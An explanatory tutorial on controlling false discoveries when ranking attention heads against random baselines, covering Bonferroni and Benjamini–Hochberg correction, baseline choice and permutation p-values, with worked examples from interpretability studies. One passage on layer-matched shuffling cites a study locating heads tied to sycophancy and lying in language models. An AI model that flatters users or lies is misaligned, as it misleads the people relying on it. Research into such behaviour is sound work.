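# Controlling false discoveries when ranking attention heads and other model components against random baselines

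## Why a ranking of model components needs a statistical test

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. In much of this work, researchers pick a behaviour, such as repeating a word that occurred earlier in a text, and score each component of the network by how much it seems to contribute. They then rank the components by score and report the top ones as responsible for the behaviour. A component is any part that can be scored individually, such as an attention head, a neuron, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits the first network's activity into more readable pieces).

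Ranking components by score always puts some at the top, even if none of them does what the researchers are looking for. A statistical test compares the top scores with the scores that chance alone would produce.

### Attention heads and how researchers score them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes weights that add up to one over the tokens available to it, and uses them to average information from those positions. This moves information from one part of the text to another. The layer then combines the outputs of its heads and passes on the result. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

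The score that is easiest to compute comes straight from the attention weights. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, studied transformers trained on protein sequences, where the tokens are amino acids. They measured what share of a head's strong attention links joined amino acids that touch in the folded protein. For the best head of one model the share was about 45%, while only 1.3% of all pairs touch. This is suggestive but weak evidence that the model relies on the head, because attention patterns can be altered drastically without changing the predictions, as in experiments reviewed by Kadem and Zheng (2026) in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

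Ablation tests more directly whether a model relies on a head. The researcher replaces the head's output with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measures how much worse the model performs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. The model sees four words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. Each head's score was how much ablating it lowered the log-probability of that fourth word.

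Activation patching is similar to ablation but more targeted. The researcher replaces a head's output in one run of the model with its output from another run. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tampered with a model's internal activity at one of ten positions and asked the model which position it was. They then replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output from an untampered run, and scored the head by the drop in accuracy.

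A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a component's output, and its accuracy serves as the component's score. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) identified the abstract pattern of a sequence (AAABAAA, for instance) with 100% accuracy from the outputs of a group of heads.

All of these scores come from a finite set of prompts, so they are noisy. A different set of prompts would give somewhat different scores and, at least lower in the ranking, a somewhat different order.

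### A ranking with nothing in it

Suppose that none of the 144 heads has anything to do with the behaviour, and that each score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. One head will still rank first, with a score that averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A head picked in advance would score that high about once in 200 tries. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) describe this problem, usually called the winner's curse, in which people who select variables for their large measured impact overestimate that impact.

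In a test of a component's score, the null hypothesis is that the component does not have the claimed effect. The null distribution is the spread of scores expected if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually build it by scoring something random or free of signal, such as randomly chosen heads or a probe trained on shuffled labels. The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a score at least as high as the one observed. With random draws, researchers estimate it by counting how many draws reach the observed score. If the p-value is at or below a threshold, usually 0.05, the researcher declares a discovery. The discovery is false if the null hypothesis is true.

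A p-value of 0.03 means that if the head were a fluke, it would have a 3% chance of scoring at least this high. This is not the probability that the head is a fluke, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that it is one.

At a threshold of 0.05, a single test of a head without any effect has a 5% chance of a false discovery. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, when none has an effect, gives

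$$144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$$

false discoveries on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{144} \approx 0.999.$$

So if a paper reports seven significant heads in GPT-2 small at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, that is about as many as we would expect from noise alone. The problem is worse in larger models. Llama-3.1-70B, which Pinier and colleagues studied, has 5,120 heads, so we would expect 256 discoveries from noise alone.

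The expected number of false discoveries is 7.2 whether or not the tests are independent, but the 99.9% chance of at least one assumes independence. Heads in one model, scored on the same prompts, tend to be correlated, since an unusual batch of prompts can raise many scores together. In the most extreme case, all 144 tests give the same result. Then 95% of studies would contain no false discoveries and 5% would contain 144, which still averages 7.2 per study. Real rankings fall somewhere between this case and independence, and it is usually hard to say where.

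### Which error rate to control

A family of tests is the set of tests for which a researcher controls a joint error rate. For a ranking, the family should normally contain every component that could have ranked first, including those the paper never mentions. If the best of 144 heads has a p-value of 0.008 and the paper covers only the top five, correcting for five tests gives 5 × 0.008 = 0.04, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. But when no head has an effect, the smallest of 144 independent p-values averages about 0.007, so 0.008 is about what chance alone would produce.

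The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery in the family. The simplest way to keep it below 0.05 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small, that gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), a study of heads that check whether a token has appeared before, uses this threshold. The guarantee holds no matter how the tests depend on one another, but the threshold is so strict that heads with real but modest effects often miss it.

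The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries, counted as zero when there are none. With V false discoveries among R in total,

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

The standard way to control the false discovery rate (FDR) is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which sorts the p-values and compares them with a cut-off that rises with rank. A researcher who controls the FDR at 0.10 and selects 20 heads should allow for about two of them being false. The 0.10 limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the study, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be lower or much higher. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which applies a different FDR method to autoencoder features, suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".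 That wording is too strong, because FDR control does not limit the share of false positives in a particular list.

*Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of online statistics notes, points out that the false discovery rate (FDR) and the family-wise error rate are equal when no component has an effect. Every discovery is then false, so the share of false discoveries is one if there are any discoveries and zero if there are none. The average of that share is the probability of making any discovery. In this case, controlling the FDR at 0.05 therefore limits that probability to 0.05, just as controlling the family-wise error rate at 0.05 does. When some components have real effects, controlling the FDR finds more of them but lets in some false discoveries.

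FDR is the natural choice for a list of candidates that someone will follow up. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* gives the example of a brain scan divided into about 16,000 small blocks of tissue, each tested separately, where wrongly marking one or two blocks as active does little harm to the map. Similarly, one or two false positives do little harm in a list of thirty heads that researchers will go on to test by ablation.

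A claim about one named head, such as head 7 of layer 5, requires controlling the family-wise error rate. Even if 90% of the heads on a list are genuine, that one may not be. Strong heads can also let weak ones onto the list. At an FDR of 0.10, ninety heads with large effects leave room for about ten false ones, mostly near the bottom. If a researcher chose the head before seeing any scores, for example because an earlier paper named it, there is only one test and no correction is needed.

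### The case for leaving exploratory rankings uncorrected

Many interpretability researchers would say that a search doesn't need this much statistical machinery, because the ranking only shows where to look and the evidence comes from the interventions that follow. For example, when Zou and colleagues patched heads one at a time, most had almost no effect on accuracy. In each of three models, they picked out the one or two heads whose patching reduced accuracy most and named them "router heads". They then redirected the attention of those heads from the position they had tampered with to another one. Averaged over the test settings, the new position became the most frequent answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in one. Redirecting a head that had ranked at the top by luck would be unlikely to change the answers this way. A strict correction at the search stage might also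 have excluded heads that an intervention would have confirmed.

This seems right as long as the intervention is actually carried out and is demanding enough. An ordinary second test offers less protection than it might seem to. In the earlier example of 144 heads without effects, about seven pass the first test at 0.05. If those are retested on fresh data at the same threshold, an average of 0.36 false heads pass both tests, and the chance that at least one does is about 30% if all the tests are independent. In practice, the second round is often less clean than this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that methods for finding circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out a task) often scan many candidates and refine the hypothesis along the way, and that estimates designed for a fixed sample can then mislead.

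Following up on a ranking also takes work. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked the 324 heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity, by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes. He then ran 13 ablation conditions, each on 280 gene perturbations. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads did no significant damage to the model's predictions, while removing 20 random heads did a little. A correction might not have spared him this work, since the top heads did score well above average on the measure he ranked by, but the case illustrates how much work it can take to check one ranking properly. Kendiukhov notes that other studies had already used attention-derived scores as proxies for gene regulation without rigorous validation.

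The better reason to correct for multiple comparisons is that other researchers reuse published shortlists. They build on heads that nobody has tested individually, so they need to know how many are likely to be false positives. A shortlist that stays within a project can use a looser threshold, as long as the team has time to follow up on the heads it lets through. Once the p-values exist, a correction takes only a few lines of code, so a paper can easily report both the raw ranking and the heads that survive correction.

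### How the practice entered interpretability

An early paper by Burns and colleagues, first circulated in 2019, treated interpretation as a multiple-testing problem. They tested parts of a model's input, such as words or image regions, rather than its internal components. Their Interpretability Randomization Test replaces one part of the input with random but plausible substitutes, runs the model on each, and computes a p-value from how often the substitutes produce an output statistic at least as high as the original's. They then use the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to select the important parts. Because any change to a neural network's input changes its output at least slightly, the null hypothesis that a part has no effect is always false. They therefore tested whether the original output was surprisingly high compared with the outputs from the substitutes.

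A year later Vig and colleagues applied the idea to attention heads. They checked whether each head's attention matched a protein property more often than the background rate, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of heads, and compared the results with those from a copy of the model with shuffled attention weights. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied groups of neurons in image classifiers. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer and combined the comparisons into p-values for whole networks. They applied BH across architectures, grouping methods and measures, so their correction supports claims about kinds of network but not about which individual groups are important.

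Practice in 2026 is still uneven. Huang ran one test instead of 144. She picked the five highest-scoring heads on half of the data and compared their average effect on the other half with that of 1,000 random sets of five heads. The chosen heads averaged 0.412 on her log-probability score, the random sets averaged 0.029, and no random set matched the chosen heads. This is sound evidence for the five as a group, but it doesn't show whether each of them contributes. Pinier and colleagues removed heads in order of rank and compared the damage with the average of only five random removals of the same size. They relied on repetition across 17 models rather than a test for each head. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies BH to its later experiments but concedes that the correction of its earlier head-level results "remains incomplete".

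Applying BH to every head is also not enough. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, tracked how strongly each head in a video-generating model concentrated its attention on a few frames as training went on. They tested each head for a bend in that curve, with BH at 0.05 across all the heads of a run. In their four main runs, of 448 or 588 heads each, between 226 and 496 heads passed. Also requiring the concentration to rise by more than a fixed amount left between 16 and 75. They treat the test as a screening step because their checks suggested that it rejects true null hypotheses too often. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports a similar outcome, with 94 of 96 heads surviving correction, and calls the correction uninformative there. BH relies on the p-values it is given, so when nearly every head passes, it is more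 useful to check whether the null distribution was a sensible choice.

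## Choosing the random baseline

An attention head's p-value depends on the random baseline. Shuffled labels, randomly chosen heads and an untrained copy of the model can all supply a null distribution, but each corresponds to a different null hypothesis, and rejecting one does not rule out the others. The table lists the common choices for a single head.

| Baseline | One draw from the null distribution | Null hypothesis |
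|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The same head, scored after a random reassignment of the examples' labels | The head's output has no association with the labels |
| Positions where nothing is decided | The same head, scored at points in the text where the model is not making the decision under study | The head's effect is not specific to the decision |
| Other heads | A random head, or set of heads, from the same model | The head scores no higher than a typical head |
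| Matched heads | A random head from the same layer, or one with similar attention | The head scores no higher than a typical head of that kind |
| Reinitialised model | The head at the same place in a copy of the model with new random weights | Training added nothing to the score |

### What each baseline tests

Shuffling labels suits scores that measure an association, such as the accuracy of a probe. In neuroscience, for example, *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts from brain recordings which of ten digits a person has in mind. The researchers kept the classifier's predictions for 1,000 test examples, shuffled the true labels 100,000 times, and recomputed the accuracy each time. The median accuracy was 10.0% and the 99th percentile was 12.2%. An accuracy of 13% would therefore be good evidence of some association, though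 the classifier would still be wrong on most examples.

Another option is to shuffle the training labels and fit a new probe for every draw. This takes far more computation, and *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that randomising the training moves the null hypothesis to the model itself. Shuffling the training labels tests whether a probe gains more from the true labels than from random ones, whereas shuffling the test labels tests whether one fitted probe's predictions are related to the labels.

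Shuffling doesn't show where an association comes from. A film review containing the word "terrible" is probably negative, and that word is in the input before any head acts on it. A probe can therefore detect sentiment from almost any head that passes on information about the words. A reinitialised model has the same input and architecture but none of the trained weights, so it shows how much of the score comes from the input alone.

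*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this comparison as a general test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of MRI scans found responses to social situations in a dead salmon. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to identify parts of speech from each layer of BERT, an early transformer, and from each layer of 100 copies with random weights. The probes on BERT beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The researchers caution that the other layers also contain the information, since much of it comes from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

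The researcher also has to decide how much of the model to randomise. In another of their experiments, on Pythia-160M, they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and randomised everything above them. Probes could predict a place's location from the embeddings of its name alone, with an R² of about 0.45. R² fell to about 0.38 after the random layers, and probes on the last layers of the trained model clearly exceeded that. The null hypothesis here was that the trained layers add nothing to the embeddings, which is narrower than the hypothesis that the whole model learned nothing.

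A reinitialised model is usually a poor baseline for ablation scores. With random weights, the model cannot do the task, so removing one of its heads changes performance very little. Nearly every head in the trained model would score higher, including heads unrelated to the task.

Comparing a head with other heads in the same model measures it only relative to those heads. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) checked where four heads that ablation had singled out in Gemma 4 31B fell in a separate ranking of 192 heads by how strongly they copy text. All four were in the top 38. When the copying scores were shuffled among the 192 heads, all four landed in the top 38 with a probability of 0.0013. This indicates that the four heads copy more than typical heads do, but it doesn't measure how much a typical head copies.

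### One head, two verdicts

Suppose that a probe on head 7 of layer 5 classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 71% accuracy. The researcher shuffles the labels 999 times, and the best shuffled accuracy is 55%. Counting the real score as one of the draws, as is standard, gives

$$p = \frac{0 + 1}{999 + 1} = 0.001.$$

The researcher then reinitialises the model 99 times and trains a probe on the same head in each copy. In 43 copies the accuracy is at least 71%, which gives

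$$p = \frac{43 + 1}{99 + 1} = 0.44.$$

Both p-values are correct. The head's output carries information about sentiment, but there is no evidence that training put it there. A paper that reported only the first p-value would mislead most readers.

These numbers are invented, but the *Dead Salmons* experiments include a very similar case, with whole layers in place of heads. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 reinitialised copies, although the later layers came closer.

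*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tests the first head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This head matters for questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying its output from another subtraction prompt raised that log-probability by 1.338. The first result would suggest that the head carries the instruction to add if the baseline were no change, but the second rise was larger, so the experiment gives no reason to conclude that the head carries that instruction. The comparison has no p-values, so it is weaker evidence against an addition-specific effect than a full test would be.

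### Why the ranked heads cannot serve as their own baseline

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can never produce a discovery if the null distribution is the ranking of the heads itself. Researchers may be tempted to use the ranking this way because they have already scored every head.

Take m heads with no ties, and compare each one with the other m − 1. The head of rank i has i − 1 heads above it. The empirical p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b of the B null draws score at least as high as the head under test. Here b = i − 1 and B = m − 1, so

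$$p_{(i)} = \frac{(i-1)+1}{(m-1)+1} = \frac{i}{m}.$$

BH at level q accepts the first k heads, where k is the largest i that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{q\,i}{m}.$$

Substituting i/m for the p-value and cancelling leaves 1 ≤ q. Since q is always below 1, the condition fails at every rank.

In GPT-2 small, with 144 heads and q = 0.10, the top head has a p-value of 1/144, or 0.0069, but the threshold is 0.00069. Every other head's p-value is also ten times its threshold. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so a top head whose removal destroys performance on the task gets the same p-value as one that narrowly beats the runner-up.

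Leaving out the correction doesn't help. At a threshold of 0.05, exactly seven heads of GPT-2 small are significant in every study, because 7/144 is below 0.05 and 8/144 is above it.

One way around this problem is to fit a normal distribution to the scores and calculate how far out the top heads lie. A strong head can then pass, but its p-value depends on the assumed shape of the tail, where there are hardly any scores to check the assumption. A better way is to test only one set of heads that the researcher fixed beforehand, as in Huang's test of five heads. Other heads are a workable baseline for such a test. There are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144, so the p-value can be very small if the set is unusual.

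### Which heads belong in the control pool

Many researchers remove the selected heads from the pool before drawing random ones, because a control set that contains some of the selected heads will show some of their effect. With large sets, the overlap is considerable. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) selected the top 100 heads in each of three audio language models and estimated that 100 random heads with the same distribution over layers would include about 20 of the selected ones.

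Removing the top-ranked heads from the pool biases the test toward false discoveries, and the bias is severe on the data used for the ranking. Suppose 144 heads have scores that are pure noise, and the top 11 are removed from the pool. Each of the 11 scores higher than all 133 remaining heads, which gives it a p-value of 1/134, or 0.0075. The BH cut-off at rank 11 is 0.10 × 11/144, or 0.0076, so all 11 pass. The same scores gave no discoveries when every head stayed in the pool, and neither result depended on what the heads do.

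Scoring the heads again on new data removes most of this bias but not all of it. Suppose one of the 144 heads has a huge effect, the rest have none, and someone picks five at random. The chance that the pick includes the important head is 5/144, or about 3.5%. If it does, and the five are then excluded from the pool, no control set can contain the important head, so with 1,000 draws the pick gets a p-value of 0.001. Random picks therefore get this p-value about 3.5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

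For a p-value, it is safer to draw controls from all heads, including the selected ones, because a set picked at random then has the same distribution as its controls. Excluding the selected heads is reasonable for estimating how much they differ from the rest of the model. However, if the selected set includes nine of the twelve heads in a layer, a layer-matched control that excludes them has only three heads to draw from in that layer.

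Heads outside the selected set can also contaminate the random controls, because no ranking finds every head that does the task. If six of GPT-2 small's heads do the task equally well, about 19% of random sets of five contain at least one of them. A selected set with one of these six heads and four inert ones would then get a p-value of about 0.10 on average. This contamination hides real effects but doesn't create false ones, so it matters most when the result is negative.

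It can be hard to confirm that a random set gave an unusually high result because it happened to include important heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), ablating one random set of heads in Pythia 1B, layer-matched to the selected set, gave a result of 36.05%, while eight further random sets averaged 8%. The researchers ablated the suspected heads separately and could not reproduce the effect. The effect also remained when they removed those heads from the set.

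The choice of pool can also reverse a conclusion. Das's models listened to six speakers and had to describe what one of them talked about. Forcing the hundred selected heads to attend to a particular speaker made the model describe that speaker in most trials. In one model, SALMONN, 74 of the hundred heads were also among the top hundred of the text-only model it was built from. Forcing only those 74 heads worked in 77.5% of trials, better than all five layer-matched random sets from outside the hundred. But random sets of 74 from within the hundred averaged 86.4%. The shared heads therefore work better than heads outside the hundred but, as far as this test shows, no better than the other selected heads. Das does not claim that the shared heads work because they are shared.

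### Matching on layer and attention

Heads in different layers differ in ways that have little to do with any particular task. Late layers act on the output almost directly, while early layers affect everything after them. If the selected heads cluster in a few layers, comparing them with random heads from the whole model partly measures differences between layers.

A layer-matched random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. In Das's study, if layers are ignored, two random sets of 100 heads would share about 10 heads in a model with 1,024 heads and about 6 in a model with 1,600. Matching on layer raised the expected overlap to between 19 and 25. The observed overlaps between audio and text heads, 66 to 74, are far above either baseline, but an overlap of 20 would have looked striking against the unmatched baseline even though layer-matched random sets share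 about that many heads by chance.

Looser matching is not a safe substitute. Das also drew random heads from the range of layers the selected heads span, without matching the number in each layer. In Ultravox, the only model with both kinds of control for the full hundred, both looser draws had a stronger effect than eight of the ten layer-matched draws.

When comparing two rankings, the equivalent baseline is to shuffle heads only within their layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) did this for heads involved in sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and in lying. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, one of eight models, the top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for lying had 13 in common, where chance would give about one. The overlap stayed significant in all eight models, with p-values below 0.0001. *Borrowed Geometry* shuffled scores across layers instead. Three of its four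 heads are in layer 27, so if heads in that layer tend to copy text, its p-value of 0.0013 is too small.

Besides layer, random heads most often need to match the selected heads in how much attention they pay to the relevant part of the input. Some heads attend heavily to a recording or an image regardless of the question. Das ranked the heads in Ultravox first by how much attention they paid to the speaker in question, and then by the share of their audio attention that went to that speaker. The top 100 heads in the two rankings had 4 in common. The first set redirected the model in 1.7% of trials and the second in 99.0%, although the sets are also about seventeen layers apart, so depth may explain part of the difference.

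*Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how models compare two images, matched its controls on attention. For each selected head, the control was the unused head whose attention from the second image to the first was closest to it. The study excluded the selected heads from the controls, along with the highest-scoring heads on its selection measure, three times as many as it had selected. In one of four comparisons, the matched heads closed about 40% of the gap between the selected heads and layer-matched random ones. In the other three, they did about as well as the random heads. Because the exclusions remove nearly every head that might do the task, these controls probably make the selected heads look somewhat better than a fair draw would. Controls can also be matched on both layer and attention, as in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026).

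Matching random heads too closely to the head being tested can hide a real effect. If a head does its job by attending to the image, random heads matched on that attention may do the same job. Attention to the image is a nuisance variable if the claim is that the head responds to the question, but it is part of the mechanism if the claim is that the head brings in information from the image.

### Hundreds of discoveries where nothing is decided

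*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) shows most clearly what a wrong baseline does. It used Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 attention heads (40 layers of 40), to read hospital discharge summaries and assign diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so it chooses the first letter, which indicates a broad clinical area, at a single token.

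Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred the letter it wrote over the other possible letters, as the log-odds of that letter. This is the margin. A head's importance is the amount of margin that ablating it removes:

$$I_h = \text{margin} - \text{margin with head } h \text{ ablated}.$$

The study measured the importance of the most promising heads at each position by ablating them, and estimated the importance of the rest from gradients. It did this for 100 reasoning traces, the texts that the model writes while working out the codes, and averaged each head's importance within each trace, which gave 100 values per head. A one-sample t-test then checked whether the mean of those values differed from zero, and BH at 0.05 corrected for testing 1,600 heads.

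To calibrate the method, Saha Roy ran the same procedure at 20 random positions in each trace where the model was not choosing a code. Each position was at least eight tokens from any code, and a random letter stood in for the chosen one. Although there was no choice to detect, the procedure classified 309 heads as positive and 282 as negative, a total of 591, or 37% of the model's heads. The top 16 heads had an average effect of 0.16 nats (units of natural log-odds) at these positions, compared with 0.26 at real decisions.

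This happens because some heads affect letters generically. Wherever they act, they make the model's distribution over letters sharper or flatter, which shifts the margin of any letter at any position, consistently across traces.

No multiplicity correction, however strict, could have caught this, because the 591 results were not false discoveries in the sense that BH controls. Each t-test's null hypothesis was that the head's average effect is zero, and the test correctly rejected it for heads with a generic effect. The error was to conclude from a nonzero effect that the head takes part in the decision, and BH does not check whether the hypotheses tested were the right ones.

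A stricter threshold would only have removed the weaker generic heads. The Bonferroni threshold for 1,600 heads is 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. With 100 traces, a head passes if its mean effect is at least about 0.44 standard deviations from zero. With 1,000 traces, 0.13 is enough. Collecting more data therefore makes the problem worse, because even very small generic effects eventually become significant.

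Saha Roy's solution was to change the null hypothesis. For each trace, the study subtracted a head's mean importance at the undecided positions from its mean importance at the decisions, and ranked heads by the difference. As a check, it compared two halves of the undecided positions in the same way and found 0 discoveries in either direction.

That check is necessary, but it doesn't confirm that the subtraction removes every generic effect from the real decisions. Both halves contain the same generic effects, which cancel whatever their size, so a result of zero confirms that the t-test and BH behave properly on differences. Conditions are different at the real decisions, where the model strongly favours the letter it writes, with a median margin of +6.02. The random letter at the undecided positions has a median margin of −4.95. A head that sharpens preferences would raise the first margin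 and lower the second, and subtracting that negative effect would increase the head's score. Using a letter that the model already favours at the undecided positions would give a closer match.

The top of Saha Roy's ranking does not seem to depend on this. The ten heads with the highest raw importance kept their ranks after the subtraction, and the raw ranking shared none of its top 16 heads with the ranking at undecided positions. Ablating the top eight heads after subtraction removed 62% of the margin in the median trace, while ablating eight random heads removed almost none. Less evidence supports the ranking further down the list. After the subtraction, 429 heads still had a significantly positive effect on the choice of first letter and 546 a significantly negative one.

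An earlier version of the method failed the same kind of check even more clearly. It scored heads by how closely their output pointed in a direction associated with the correct codes. With no signal present, BH at 0.10 should make any discoveries in at most about 80 of 800 trials. It made some in all 800, because every head has its own stable alignment with any fixed direction. The head this score selected most often, in 42 of 100 traces, ranked only 128th for the choice of first letter under the later method.

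Zero is a poor baseline for many other scores. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured how closely a head's output aligns with the vector that the head computes from the current token. In the largest of nine models, the average alignment was 0.340, but the alignment with vectors from randomly chosen earlier tokens was 0.198, or 58% of that. Across the nine models, this random baseline ranged from 48% to 63% of the alignment with the current token's vector.

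### A procedure for choosing the baseline

1. Write down the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "Head 7 of layer 5 is important for coding" is too vague to test. "Removing head 7 of layer 5 hurts the choice of the first letter more than it hurts other letters" can be tested.

2. Choose a baseline under which that sentence would be false and as much as possible stays the same. For a claim that a head carries information about a label, shuffle the labels. If the claim is that the model learned this in training, reinitialise the model. A claim about one particular decision needs positions without that decision, and a claim that some heads matter more than others needs random heads. If the claim has two parts, test both and report the larger p-value.

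3. Match the controls on layer, and on any other property that could raise the score without making the claim true. State which heads were in the pool and whether it included the selected ones.

4. Run the whole pipeline at least once on data with no signal, from scoring and selection to the final correction. Shuffling has to come before the selection, or the selected heads keep their advantage. The run should also repeat any choices made along the way. When *Borrowed Geometry* allowed for picking the best of three scores and the best of three cut-offs, its p-value rose from 0.0013 to 0.0133.

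With no signal, BH at 0.05 should return an empty list in at least 95% of runs. A single run that returns hundreds of heads is enough to reject the pipeline. A single empty list is weaker evidence, since a pipeline that fails in a third of runs would still produce one most of the time. After twenty empty lists in a row, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 14%. Saha Roy also tried the test on synthetic noise, where computing the p-values from bootstrap percentiles gave 13 discoveries. The study used the t-test instead.

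## Computing a p-value from random draws

Once a researcher has chosen a baseline, getting a p-value for a head is mostly a matter of counting:

1. Score the head on the real data.
2. Produce B draws from the null distribution and score each of them in the same way.
3. Count the draws that score at least as high as the head, and call this number b.
4. Compute

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value count the head's own score among the draws. They keep the p-value above zero, and the test isn't valid without them.

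### Why the estimator is valid

A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t. Suppose that the null hypothesis is true and that the head's score and the B draws are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when we reorder them. Leave ties aside for now. Nothing distinguishes the head's score from the other B values, so it is equally likely to hold any of the B + 1 ranks. The number of draws above it is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to B, and the p-value takes each of the values 1/(B+1), 2/(B+1), …, 1 with probability 1/(B+1). For any threshold t,

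$$P(p \le t) = \frac{\lfloor t(B+1) \rfloor}{B+1} \le t,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

This holds for any number of draws and any shape of null distribution. With 19 draws, a head reaches p = 0.05 only by scoring above all 19, which happens by chance one time in 20. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that the only drawback of using few draws is lower power to detect real effects.

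Exchangeability is easy to justify when each draw is a new, independent sample from the null distribution. Label shuffles need more care because they all rearrange the same data. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the estimator is valid for random shuffles if the permitted shuffles form an algebraic group. This means that leaving the labels unchanged counts as a permitted shuffle, every permitted shuffle can be undone by a permitted shuffle, and two permitted shuffles in a row amount to a permitted one. The set of all shuffles meets these conditions. "Balanced" shuffles, which leave exactly half of each class with its true label so that any real effect cancels out, do not meet them and produce too many false discoveries.

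The group condition is unnecessary if the researcher assigned the labels at random, for instance by randomly choosing which prompts would contain a misleading hint. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) explains that new assignments drawn from the same design then give a valid p-value.

### What goes wrong with b/B

Many software packages leave out the ones and report b/B. This is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a null draw reaches the head's score, and it gets closer to that probability as B grows. But an estimate sometimes falls below the threshold when the true probability is above it. Phipson and Smyth calculate how often a test based on b/B rejects a true null hypothesis at threshold α:

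$$P\left(\frac{b}{B} \le \alpha\right) = \frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1}.$$

With 100 draws and a threshold of 0.05, this is 6/101, or 0.059, which does little harm in a single test.

The error matters much more under multiple testing because thresholds become very small. However strict the threshold, a head without any effect still has a 1/(B+1) chance of beating every draw, and b/B is then zero. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00035. With 100 draws, each head without an effect passes with probability 0.0099, more than 28 times too often. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is

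$$1 - \left(\frac{100}{101}\right)^{144} \approx 0.76$$

instead of 0.05. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each, where about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had an effect. No correction can remove these, because zero multiplied by the number of tests is still zero. Zeros also turn up in work on attention heads: 138 of 588 heads had p = 0 in one run by Ha and colleagues, although adding the ones did not change which heads they selected.

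### When the same shuffle comes up twice

Random shuffling can produce the same arrangement more than once, and it can also reproduce the original labels. In that case (b+1)/(B+1) is still valid but slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth give an exact p-value. Suppose that the possible shuffles, including the original labelling, give M distinct and equally likely scores. If we went through all of them, the p-value would be one of 1/M, 2/M, …, 1, each equally likely under the null hypothesis. When it is j/M, the number of random draws that reach the head's score follows a binomial distribution with B trials and success probability j/M. Averaging over j gives

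$$p_{\text{exact}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} F\left(b;\, B,\, \tfrac{j}{M}\right),$$

where F is the probability that the binomial count is at most b.

With five prompts of each of two kinds, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. If none of 100 random shuffles reaches the head's score, the exact p-value is 0.0080, compared with 0.0099 from the simpler formula. If four shuffles reach it, the values are 0.0475 and 0.0495. The function *permp* in the R package *statmod* calculates the exact p-value, but with only 252 arrangements it is easier to test them all. With twenty prompts of each kind there are about 138 billion arrangements, and the difference between the two p-values becomes negligible.

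### One-sided tests, two-sided tests and ties

A test of whether the top heads help with a task should be one-sided, counting only random draws that score at least as high as the head. A two-sided test also detects heads that work against the task, like those in Saha Roy's study. The simplest version computes a p-value in each direction and doubles the smaller one. Without the doubling, choosing the direction after seeing the score makes a false discovery twice as likely.

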